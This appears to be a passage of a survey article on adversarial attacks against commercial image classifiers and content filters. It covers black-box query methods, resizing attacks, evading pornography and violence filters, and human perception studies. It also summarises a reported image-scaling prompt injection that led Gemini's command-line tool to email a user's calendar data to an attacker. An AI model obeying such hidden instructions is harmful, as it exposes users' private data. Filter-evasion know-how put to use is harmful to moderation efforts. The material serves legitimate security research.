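When the replies contained no scores, Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score by adding faint random noise to the image 50 times and averaging how high the wanted label ranked in the replies. The closer an image is to the edge of the label's region, the more often the noise makes it lose that label. NES can estimate the gradient of this average, but each estimate takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries. The median number of queries rose to 2.7 million, and the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images.

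### One direction at a time

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced SimBA, a method that needs no gradient estimate and takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The program picks a direction at random from a fixed set, adds a small step in that direction to the image and queries the target. If the score for the correct label falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it subtracts the step instead, and if that doesn't lower the score either, it discards the direction. Then it picks another direction.

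NES uses 50 queries to choose one step, while SimBA uses one or two. Guo and colleagues argue that the exact direction of a step matters little if a decision boundary is close.

The directions are all at right angles to each other and the program never uses one twice, so after T accepted steps of size ε, the L2 norm of the change is √T · ε. With the attack's step size of 0.2, 400 accepted steps give a norm of √400 × 0.2 = 4.

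In the simplest version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. A step of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 changes that value by 51 on the 0–255 scale. The first accepted step therefore exceeds an L∞ limit of 16/255, although the final change has a small L2 norm. Another version uses smooth wave patterns that spread over the whole picture. On a sample photograph, either adding or subtracting the pattern lowered the correct label's score for 98% of these patterns, compared with 73% of single colour values.

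In Guo and colleagues' untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the single-value version succeeded on 98.6% of images with an average of 1,665 queries, while the NES attack succeeded on 85.4% with an average of 28,174. Restricting the search to smooth patterns made the wave version faster for most images, with a median of 582 queries against 944 for the single-value version. But in targeted attacks, this restriction caused the wave version to fail on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while the single-value version succeeded on all of them.

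Guo and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision and counted an attack as successful if it removed the original top three labels from the service's reply. They succeeded on 70% of 50 random images after 5,000 queries per image. A low-frequency version of the Boundary Attack, described below, succeeded on 25%, but it did not use the scores.

This is a much better measurement than a single example, though the success rule is loose. In the example shown, a picture of camera equipment, the top label changed from "Camera Accessory" to "Weapon", at 94%. But Google's reply to the unaltered picture already included "Gun" at 61% and "Weapon" at 53%, so the attack strengthened an existing mistake. "Optical Instrument", a correct label, was still in the final reply at 59%.

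### Starting from the wrong answer

If the service returns only a label, most small changes to a correctly labelled picture don't change the reply. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which avoids this problem by starting from an image that already has the wrong label. This can be random noise for an untargeted attack, and is a photograph of the target for a targeted one. The attack then moves the image closer to the original picture while keeping it misclassified.

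1. Take a small random step sideways, which leaves the distance to the original unchanged.
2. Take a small step toward the original.
3. Query the target. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. If not, go back and draw another random step.
4. Adjust the step sizes. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, make them smaller.

The sideways steps move the image along the decision boundary until it reaches a point closer to the original. The attack ends when no further step toward the original works.

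In one example, the attack turned a photograph of a Dalmatian into a picture of a tiger cat that the model still labelled as a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people could see no trace of the dog. Making the difference from the original cat picture as small as possible took far more queries, an average of 1.2 million for ResNet-50. The final differences were about as small as those produced by the best white-box attacks. Withholding scores therefore increases the number of queries an attacker needs but does not prevent the attack.

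Brendel and colleagues tested two Clarifai models, one that recognises over 500 brands and one that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returns scores, but their attack did not use them. They cropped the pictures to 100 by 100 pixels and counted an attack as successful if the model returned a different name or none. They show five adversarial images for each model but give no success rate or query count.

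Clarifai's models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most of the changes had a mean square between 0.001 and 0.01, or about 8 to 25 steps per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. On the ImageNet networks, the typical change was less than a tenth of a step. Some of the Clarifai images show slight noise.

### Better guesses

The Boundary Attack draws its sideways steps without any preference, so most of them are useless. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Guessing Smart*, made three kinds of step more likely. They replaced independent noise with smooth, cloud-like patterns known as Perlin noise. They concentrated the change on regions where the current image still differs from the original, since any change elsewhere would have to be undone later. And they tilted each step toward the gradient of a surrogate model:

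new step = (1 − w) · random step + w · surrogate step

With w at 0.5 or below, a misleading surrogate slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

They made targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with Inception v3 as the target and a limit of 15,000 queries.

| Preferences used | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Surrogate only | 38% |
| Regions only | 44% |
| Smooth patterns only | 57% |
| Smooth patterns and regions | 80% |
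| All three | 85% |

The surrogate was weak, as transfer alone succeeded on only 9% of the pictures, but adding its gradient to the other two preferences still raised the success rate by five percentage points. With all three, the median was 5,432 queries, fewer than the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues needed with full scores. The comparison slightly favours Brunner and colleagues, because they limited the L2 norm of the change, which lets individual values change by more than the L∞ budget in the other test.

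They also produced two images for Google Cloud Vision. The first made the service label a person as a bear after 346 queries. To succeed, the attack had to make the first label contain the word "bear", as in "grizzly bear", and remove labels such as "face" and "person". The second took 1,000 queries to remove "pedestrian", "person", "walking" and related labels from Google's reply to a street scene. The reply still included "Vehicle" and "Car", with "Fun" added.

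These success rules are strict and realistic, but each result is a single image, and the changes are visible. In the earlier version of *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) state that the bear image was only 64 by 64 pixels, which leaves 12,288 values to search instead of 268,203. They also give a looser rule, with "bear" anywhere in the top three labels. The L2 norms they report work out to an average change of about 13 steps per value for the bear and 11 for the street scene. They believe an unsuspecting viewer would mistake the noise in the street scene for camera noise, but they did not test this.

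### Evolutionary attacks

A genetic algorithm is another way to search without a gradient. The program keeps a set of altered pictures, selects those closest to the goal, then combines them and adds new random changes. Kim and Woo (2018) used one against commercial celebrity recognition in *When George Clooney Is Not George Clooney*. Their success rate was 86.6% on Amazon's service and 100% on the service from Naver, a South Korean company. The attack needs no graphics processor, and some of the pictures were as large as 2,100 by 2,800 pixels, far larger than is usual in laboratory tests.

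*Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* (2020) describes a related method and is one of the few papers to test an attack on Alibaba's image recognition. The attack succeeded on 23 of 25 images (92%). Mao and colleagues, using transfer alone, averaged about 6% on Alibaba's service, though with different images and a different success rule.

Making a celebrity recognition service return a chosen wrong name is much harder than making it stop returning the right one. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) reports an attempt to do this to Clarifai's service, with the company's permission. The attack used an image generator instead of a limit on pixel changes and needed about 20,000 queries for one picture. The test covered five random pairs of celebrities, and Clarifai's service was more robust than the researchers' own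 face recognition model.

### Surrogates cut the number of queries

All these searches are slow because a picture has so many values to change. A surrogate model can reduce the search to fewer numbers. TREMBA, a method from 2019, uses surrogate models to train a generator that turns a list of 1,568 numbers into a perturbation. The attacker then uses queries to search for the best list.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, reduced the search to the weights of 20 surrogates in an ensemble attack. The program first makes an adversarial image with equal weights and sends it to the target. If that image fails, the program picks one surrogate and makes two new images, one with a higher weight for that surrogate and one with a lower weight. It tries both on the target, keeps the better weights and moves on to the next surrogate. Almost all the computation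 happens on the attacker's own computer.

In targeted attacks on three ImageNet networks, this method succeeded on 95.9% to 99.7% of images with an average of two to three queries. TREMBA needed 70 to 100 queries and succeeded less often. Much of the method's success comes from ordinary transfer. Against VGG-19, one of the three networks, the first image already worked 54% of the time, and adjusting the weights raised this to 96% within 50 queries.

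The same idea can work without scores. Cai and colleagues ran the search against VGG-19, saved the image from each step and sent these images one after another to each of the other networks until one fooled it. This worked nearly 100% of the time on every network except a vision transformer, whose design differs from most of the 20 surrogates. There, success rose from 18% to 63%.

The Google Cloud Vision test used 100 photographs that the service labelled correctly and a perturbation budget of 12/255. The reported untargeted success rate was 91%, with an average of 2.9 queries per image, compared with 8 queries reported for TREMBA in a similar test.

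Success here means only that the top label changed. In Google's sample reply from section 1, "Street" scores 0.87, and "Snapshot" and "Town" both score 0.85. If the score for "Street" falls by 0.03, the attack counts as a success even though every label in the reply is still correct. The 91% therefore doesn't measure how often Google's service made an error that a customer would notice. SimBA's success rate is lower, at 70%, but an attack counted as a success only if three labels disappeared.

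### The tests side by side

In the table, "scores" means the scores of the labels that the service returned, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Test | Service | Access | Goal | Budget | Images | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel and colleagues, 2017 | Clarifai, brands and celebrities | Label only | Another name or none | No fixed limit | 10 shown | – | – |
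| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Google | Scores | "Dog" for skiers | 0.1 (about 25/255) | 1 | – | Single example |
| Kim and Woo, 2018 | Amazon and Naver, celebrities | Replies | Failed recognition | – | – | – | 86.6% and 100% |
| Guo and colleagues, 2019 | Google | Scores | Top three labels gone | No fixed limit | 50 | Up to 5,000 | 70% |
| Brunner and colleagues, 2019 | Google | Labels only | "Bear" for a person | No fixed limit | 1 | 346 | Single example |
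| Brunner and colleagues, 2019 | Google | Labels only | No pedestrian labels | No fixed limit | 1 | 1,000 | Single example |
| TREMBA, 2019 | Google | Scores and surrogates | Top label changes | 12/255 | – | 8 on average | – |
| *Differential Evolution*, 2020 | Alibaba | Replies | Wrong label | – | 25 | – | 92% |
| Cai and colleagues, 2022 | Google | Scores and 20 surrogates | Top label changes | 12/255 | 100 | 2.9 on average | 91% |
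| *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack*, 2022 | Clarifai, celebrities | Replies | Chosen celebrity | No pixel limit | 5 pairs | About 20,000 | – |

On laboratory networks, the fall from thousands of queries to three reflects better methods, because the goal and the success rule stayed much the same. On commercial services, the goals became easier as the query counts fell, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from better methods.

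All these results date from 2017 to 2022, and the providers have had years to replace their models. Later work on the same companies' services includes *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), which tested Amazon's face comparison, a function that scores how similar two faces are rather than labelling pictures. The attack did well at the default threshold of 0.8, but at 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, it succeeded at most 13.70% of the time. *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (2021) also tested commercial face recognition, but with deepfakes, which replace a face instead of changing a picture slightly. Neither result shows how today's labelling services would respond to SimBA or the Boundary Attack.

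### What the queries cost

Guo and colleagues give Google's price in 2019 as $1.50 per 1,000 images. The table below uses that price and assumes that each reply takes half a second and that the attacker waits for it before sending the next image.

| Queries | Price | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Less than half a cent | 1.5 seconds |
| 300 | $0.45 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30,000 | $45 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

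Making the images takes up most of the time in the attack with three queries. Cai and colleagues needed about 18 seconds for each image with 20 surrogates on a single graphics card, so an average attack took just under a minute.

The waiting time for 30,000 queries depends on the method. The 50 probes of an NES estimate don't depend on each other, so an attacker can send them together. If the service accepts 50 images at once, the wait falls to about five minutes. With SimBA and the Boundary Attack, the attacker needs each reply before choosing the next step. At these rates, 1.2 million queries of the Boundary Attack would cost $1,800 and take a week.

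These sums don't include the risk that the provider flags the account. That risk grows with the number of queries, since thousands of near-identical uploads are easier to spot than three.

Testing many images can be expensive for researchers. SimBA's test on 50 images could have cost up to $375, and the same test on 1,000 images could have cost up to $7,500. Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with only one other attack on Google's service because the others might have cost up to $150 per image.

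## Do ordinary edits and the service's own resizing also cause errors?

The attacks described so far need a surrogate model, a series of queries or both. Ordinary edits, such as adding noise, rotating a picture or converting it to greyscale, need only free image-editing software. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tested whether such edits could fool commercial services. Their results are easy to misread because the tests measure two different properties of a classifier.

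Average-case robustness is how often a classifier stays right when pictures are damaged at random. It matters to customers with grainy photographs. Worst-case robustness is whether the classifier stays right under every change within a given limit. A model can have the first without the second, as the linear classifier in section 2 does. A successful attack proves that a model lacks worst-case robustness, but a failed attack may have missed a harmful change.

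A test of random noise can become an attack if someone picks out the noise that works. Suppose noise of a certain strength fools a service on 10% of independent draws. An attacker who tries up to 20 noise patterns of that strength and keeps the first that works will succeed 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% of the time.

### Noise

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested Google's service with impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, which replaces a share of the colour values, half with 0 and half with 255. They raised the share from 5% in steps of five percentage points until the service returned completely different labels. On 100 ImageNet photographs, this took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for all of them. A teapot was labelled "Biology" at 10% and an airplane "Bird" at 20%. With 40 photographs of faces, the service stopped detecting the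 face at an average of 23.8%.

This success rule is strict, but the noise is also strong. Changing a mid-grey value to 0 or 255 moves it by about 127 steps, and the average squared change is larger for other values. At a density of 14.25%, the root-mean-square change over the whole picture is therefore at least 127.5 × √0.1425 ≈ 48 steps, three times the maximum under a budget of 16/255. The formula treats red, green and blue separately, so about 37% of pixels have at least one wrong value at this density, and 73% do at a density of 35%.

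Hosseini and colleagues state that people would still recognise the pictures, but they did not test this. It is probably true of the teapot, since people can look past isolated specks, but less certain at 35% noise. Their experiment measures average-case robustness, because the noise does not depend on the model. Applying a simple noise filter before upload restored most of the original labels.

### Rotation, greyscale and blended pictures

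Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, tested four services with 100 ImageNet photographs of cats. Both worked at Baidu, which competes with some of the companies they tested. Their simple edits were Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, rotation and colour removal, each at four settings. They counted an attack as successful if the top label was not "cat". Taken literally, this rule would make "mammal" an error.

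| Service | Unaltered cats labelled wrongly | Success of simple edits | Success of image fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1% | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 3% | 98% | 98% |

The rates for simple edits appear to come from the most effective settings, so they don't describe a typical edit. Microsoft's 100% also includes the 42 cat images that its service got wrong before any editing.

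Goodman and Wei changed the top label Google's service gave an image nearly every time by adding 1% to 4% salt-and-pepper noise. Two years earlier, Hosseini and colleagues needed 14.25%, but they had to change all the labels, not just the top one, so the difference doesn't show that the service had become worse.

People can still easily recognise cats that are rotated, greyscale or covered with 4% salt-and-pepper noise. Cats with the Gaussian noise are harder to recognise. The noise had a variance of 0.05 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means a typical change of 57 to 114 steps out of 255 before the program cuts off values outside the range. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) also reports that rotation changed the labels Google's service gave, and that correcting the rotation before upload mostly restored them.

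Image fusion blends the photograph O with a background picture B that has a lot of fine detail:

new picture = α · O + (1 − α) · B

The success rate reached about 100% only when α was between 0.1 and 0.2. At α = 0.2, the cat keeps only 20% of its original contrast, while the background stays at 80% strength. Goodman and Wei say the cat is still visible to the naked eye, but they did not test this. A service that labels the background is describing most of what is in the image, so many of these results may not be errors. Their example at α = 0.5, where Clarifai returned no label related to the cat, is more convincing.

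### Filters for forbidden content

Errors matter more in a content filter, whose only task is to catch forbidden pictures, than in a service that labels cats. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested such filters at Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. They collected 100 pictures each of pornography, violence and politicians. They included politicians because Chinese providers offer to flag them. They kept only the pictures that a filter already caught, and counted an attack as successful if the filter's answer changed completely, for example from "porn" to "normal".

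Google's filter caught 30 of the 100 unedited violent pictures with enough confidence for them to be kept in the test, and Baidu's caught 32. Someone could therefore have got most of the pictures past either filter without editing them, and some of the success rates are based on only about 30 pictures.

Five companies and three subjects gave 11 filters to test, since not every company offered all three.

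| Edit | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 0% (pornography, Alibaba and Baidu) | 84% (violence, Baidu) |
| Gaussian noise | 2% (pornography, Baidu) | 76% (politicians, Baidu) |
| Higher brightness | 55% (pornography, Baidu) | 100% (several) |
| Pure black and white | 88% (pornography, Alibaba and Microsoft) | 100% (several) |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100% (all) | 100% (all) |

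The abstract's success rate of about 100% for these edits depends on the last row, where Li and colleagues increased the noise until the filter failed. The first two rows better show the effect of a single mild edit, which varies greatly from filter to filter.

The other three attacks use semantic segmentation, in which a program marks the pixels that belong to a person or a face. The simplest alters randomly chosen pixels in that region, up to 2,000 of the picture's 50,176. The second, local search, tries 50 single-pixel changes, keeps the ten that most reduce the filter's confidence, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds. The third, adapted from the Boundary Attack, paints over the whole person with the average background colour, then restores as many pixels as possible while the filter still labels the picture "normal".

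The 27 success rates reported for these attacks range from 8% to 100%, with a median of 67%. Only four exceed 90%, so the detailed results don't support the abstract's claim of over 90% success. Local search fooled Baidu's violence filter every time, with about 200 queries and 38 altered pixels on average, but fooled Alibaba's pornography filter only 19% of the time.

None of this involved a test with people. Li and colleagues measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio and considered 20 decibels or more acceptable. That allows a root-mean-square change of up to 25.5 steps, about the strength that Mao and colleagues called a stress test. Pictures from local search are almost certainly still easy to recognise, because so few pixels change. Politicians remained recognisable in pure black and white, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this edit made pornographic pictures much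 harder to see. They also acknowledge that the brightness changes often damaged the picture badly.

The tests divide as follows.

| Test | How the change is chosen | Robustness measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Random noise, stronger until it works | Average case |
| Goodman and Wei, simple edits | Fixed edits, four settings each | Average case, apparently at the best settings |
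| Goodman and Wei, fusion | A blend chosen without using the model | Average case, under heavy damage |
| Li and colleagues, five edits | Fixed or random edits, two of them stronger until they work | Average case |
| Li and colleagues, random pixels on the person | Random within a chosen region | Average case, for damage to the subject |
| Li and colleagues, local search and boundary method | Search guided by the filter's replies | Worst case |

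The two searches give only a lower limit on how often a harmful change exists, since a better search might find more.

### How a picture can change when it shrinks

Services usually resize an upload before classifying it (section 1), which creates another way to cause errors. The simplest method of shrinking a picture, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block and discards the rest. The grid below shows a light grey picture of 6 by 6 pixels. Shrinking it to 2 by 2 keeps only the pixels in bold, at the centre of each 3 by 3 block.

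| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | **20** | 200 | 200 | **200** | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | **200** | 200 | 200 | **20** | 200 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

An attacker has darkened two of the 36 pixels. At full size, the picture is light grey with two dark specks, but the small version has pixel values of 20 and 200 in its first row and 200 and 20 in its second, which form a strong diagonal pattern. If the program averaged all nine pixels in each block, the two dark corners would have a value of 180 and the pattern would almost vanish.

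Other common methods lie between these extremes. Bilinear scaling takes a weighted average of the nearest four pixels, and bicubic scaling does the same with the nearest 16. An 800 by 600 pixel picture shrunk to 224 by 224 has almost ten original pixels for each new one, so bilinear scaling leaves more than half of them unused.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, turned this into an attack. They begin with a source picture S, which people should see, and a small target picture T, which the model should receive. A program then looks for the attack image A as follows:

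minimise ‖A − S‖₂, subject to ‖scale(A) − T‖∞ ≤ 0.01 × 255

Every value in the shrunken image must therefore be within about 2.5 steps of the target. The calculation doesn't involve the classifier. The classifier may label the small picture correctly, but that label is wrong for the full-size picture that a person sees.

The attacker needs to know the model's input size and scaling method. Xiao and colleagues assumed a square input between 201 and 300 pixels wide and six likely scaling methods, which makes 600 combinations. They tested four combinations with each image, so 150 queries covered them all. From the replies they inferred an input size for each of the services run by Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, another Chinese internet company.

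They then took 935 pictures from 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, and hid the same sheep in each. The services of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label for every picture. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. In Mao and colleagues' tests, by comparison, the surrogate's wrong label appeared for only 3% to 10% of the transferred images, under a looser rule. All four companies acknowledged the problem.

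Again, no one tested whether people would have noticed anything. The program keeps the change small but sets no upper limit on it, and Xiao and colleagues warn that hiding a dark picture in a bright one leaves visible dots. The attack also requires an upload much larger than the model's input, and cropping or filtering before the resize can make it fail unless the attacker accounts for those steps.

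Researchers disagree about how far defences solve the problem. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) claims that its defences prevent every variant of the attack. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports reliable detection when the attack replaces the entire small picture, even if the attacker knows about the detector. But *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) found most existing defences ineffective against an attack that exploits weaknesses in the scaling step and the classifier together. Such an attack only has to make the classifier err, so it can change the small picture less than a complete replacement would.

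Many newer models accept pictures of different sizes, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes images containing text that became visible only after shrinking. The language model followed the text as an instruction, which is a prompt injection rather than a labelling error. The attack worked on several of Google's Gemini products, on Google Assistant on an Android phone and on Genspark, another AI product.

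In the most serious case, a user gave an apparently harmless image to Gemini's command-line tool, which then sent data from the user's calendar to an attacker's email address. This required a connection to another program, Zapier, in a default configuration that let the model act without asking for confirmation. Trail of Bits reports no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible on these products, but not how reliable it was. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the picture that the model receives.

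### Unknown processing also hinders attackers

If an attacker ignores resizing and cropping, many of the small changes in a query attack disappear before they reach the model, so the reply stays the same and the attacker learns nothing from those queries. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured this effect on ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. The table gives the average L2 norm of the change that HopSkipJump, an untargeted, label-only attack, needed. A smaller number means a stronger attack.

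| Processing before the model | Attacker ignores it | Attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1024 to 224, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Shrink from 1024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |

Bilinear scaling makes the attack about seven times weaker by this measure, partly because the image is larger. In the nearest-neighbour row, the norm rises by a factor of 4.6, which is 1024 divided by 224. The root-mean-square change is about 2.4 steps per colour value both with and without the resize, because the attacker has altered every pixel by the usual amount, although the service discards 95% of them. With bilinear scaling, the change rises to 3.7 steps, so the image looks somewhat worse, but much less so than the factor of seven suggests.

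To recover the loss, the attacker shrinks the picture first, in the same way as the service, and runs the attack on the small version. The service's resizing leaves a picture of the right size unchanged, so every query reaches the model intact. Afterwards the attacker calculates the smallest change to the large picture that shrinks to the successful small one:

large adversarial image = original + M⁺ · (small adversarial image − small original)

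M is the scaling method's table of weights, and its pseudo-inverse, M⁺, gives the solution with the smallest L2 norm. Recovery is nearly complete with nearest-neighbour scaling, because the whole change goes on the pixels that the service keeps, but only partial with bilinear scaling. If a new pixel is the plain average of four old ones, the attacker has to change all four by d to change it by d, which doubles the L2 norm.

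This method doesn't work for rounding or JPEG compression, so Sitawarin and colleagues instead steer the queries towards changes that survive the processing. For JPEG compression at quality 60, this reduced the norm from 9.2 to 1.5. In a targeted attack, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attacker who ignored the processing never caught up, even with more queries.

An attacker who doesn't know how the service processes images can find out by guessing and checking. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one step in one pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any disturbance that reaches the model will change at least one of these labels. The attacker then guesses a resize method and alters both images in a way that should not change the model's input if the guess is right. If both labels stay the same over repeated trials,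 the guess is probably correct.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried to identify the preprocessing, such as resizing, used by classifiers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where they could check most answers against published settings. Each experiment used ten models. Finding a typical resize took about 49 queries on average, and finding an arbitrary one between 200 and 800 pixels took 632. The attacker can reuse the result for every later image, so an attack on many images needs few extra queries per image. However, these models were openly documented, and a commercial service may use steps that are not among the attacker's guesses.

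Real services also combine several operations, and attacks that allow for them all recover much less completely. For a targeted attack called QEBA, the average norm of the change was 19 on the bare model. It rose to 283 when the system shrank the picture from 1024 to 256 pixels, cropped it to 224 and compressed it as a JPEG. Allowing for all three operations reduced the norm to 154, or about 22 steps per colour value, compared with 13 on the bare model.

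## How is it established that people still recognise the picture?

In most studies, researchers assume without checking that people still recognise the picture. The attacker's program takes a photograph that someone has already labelled, keeps the change within ε and gives the new image the old label. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, count a model as wrong if its answer differs from the label people gave the original, and they state openly that they assume a small perturbation cannot change the true class. Under this rule, a model that answered "dog" for an altered picture of a cat would be wrong even if the picture now looked like a dog. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, remark that surprisingly few researchers had tested how people see such images.

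Researchers use a limit, ε, on how much an image may change instead of asking people whether they still recognise it, probably mainly because asking people takes much more work. Mao and colleagues made 36,000 images, and having five people judge each one would have taken 180,000 judgements. A program can check almost instantly that an image stays within ε, and using the same ε also lets researchers compare attacks.

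### Where pixel norms mislead

The invented examples below use a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with norms in steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Change | L∞ | L2 | Effect on the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 16 | 16 | 6,208 | Usually none, though the noise may show |
| A black square, 100 pixels wide on white, moves one pixel to the right | 255 | 6,246 | None |
| On a speed sign, 12 white pixels turn black and close a "3" into an "8" | 255 | 1,530 | "30" becomes "80" |
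| Strokes 16 steps darker, covering 500 pixels, spell a word on a plain grey wall | 16 | 620 | A readable word appears |

Nobody would notice the shifted square without the original beside it, yet the L2 norm of the change is larger than that of noise at the full 16/255 budget. The change to the speed sign has a quarter of that norm, but it alters the sign's meaning. A limit on the L∞ norm would rule out the change to the sign but allow the word on the wall.

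Elsayed and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog. A perturbation of only 8 steps made it look more like one, even when viewed for a long time. They picked this picture by hand and did not use it in their experiment. They also noticed that their attack exploited dark regions, where a small change in pixel values can be easier to see.

### Measures closer to perception

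Structural similarity, a measure from 2004, compares two pictures window by window. For a window x of the original and the same window y of the altered image, the score is

[(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The picture's score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

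If a window has an average brightness of 128 and every value in it changes by 16 steps, both norms are the same in all three rows of the table, but the scores, calculated with the usual constants, differ.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole window becomes 16 steps brighter | 0.99 |
| Random changes of ±16 in a strongly textured window (standard deviation 50) | 0.95 |
| Random changes of ±16 in a nearly flat window (standard deviation 5) | 0.30 |

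This fits everyday experience, since noise is obvious in a clear sky and hard to see in grass. But the formula still compares pixels at the same position, so shifting a finely detailed picture by one pixel lowers its score. The altered speed sign would score close to 1, because only a few windows change.

Learned perceptual distances compare the activations that two pictures produce inside a neural network. LPIPS, a common version from 2018, uses weights fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Such distances can reflect texture and shape better than a pixel norm does, but an attacker may be able to fool the network they rely on as well.

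All these measures estimate how similar two pictures look, but similar pictures can have different content. The definition of an adversarial image requires that people still recognise the content, and testing this means asking them what the picture shows. Asking whether two pictures differ tests only whether the change is visible, and people can easily recognise a picture with obvious noise.

### Birds, bicycles and unanimous judges

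In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with no pixel limit. They argued that people would have to judge every image, because attackers could submit any picture and there would be no similar original to take the label from. They also wanted to include attacks that pixel limits miss, such as slight rotations, which may fool a model that withstands small changes to every pixel.

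The task was to tell birds from bicycles. People can do this reliably, and existing classifiers could do it perfectly on ordinary test photographs. A defending model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of unaltered pictures. Attackers had white-box access to the models.

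Several people would then label each submitted picture as a bird, a bicycle, or ambiguous. An attack would count only if they all agreed that the picture was obviously one of the two and the model confidently gave the other. One such picture would break a defence. Half the prize pool would go to the first defence to stay unbroken for 90 days after the organisers opened it to attack, and the other half would go to attackers. The organisers had not yet set the amount.

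Unanimity is a strict rule. If 90% of people would recognise a picture, five independent judges will all be right only 59% of the time. The rule therefore discards many usable attacks, but a defender can hardly dispute the ones that remain. According to Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, this procedure made it possible to accept arbitrary images.

The contest began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks: an L∞ attack, the Boundary Attack and a search over small shifts and rotations. The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project page lists the results, excluding the 20% of pictures on which each model was least confident. An ordinary ImageNet network from Google Brain was right on 100% of unaltered pictures and 92.2% of shifted and rotated ones, but on only 1.6% under the L∞ attack and 4.0% under the Boundary Attack. On December 14, 2019,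 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on unaltered pictures and under all three attacks.

The organisers wrote that they were verifying this result and preparing the full contest. A copy of the page from November 2025 still carried that notice and named no winner of the 90-day prize. The code last changed on September 17, 2020, according to Good First Issue, an index of open-source projects. The challenge appears to have ended at the warm-up stage, so its human judges probably never judged an attacker's picture.

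### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues studied whether adversarial images that transfer between networks also fool people. They made targeted images using an ensemble of ten networks, with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. The perturbation was 32/255, twice the common budget of 16/255 and large enough to notice on the screen.

In the laboratory, 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short visual processing. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between "cat" and "dog", "spider" and "snake", or "broccoli" and "cabbage", depending on the session. As a control, some pictures had the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its strength but breaks its alignment with the picture.

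*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people made more mistakes with adversarial images than with controls. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on the adversarial images. The average increase in the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Two networks outside the ensemble were much easier to fool, with the attack succeeding between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the class and condition.

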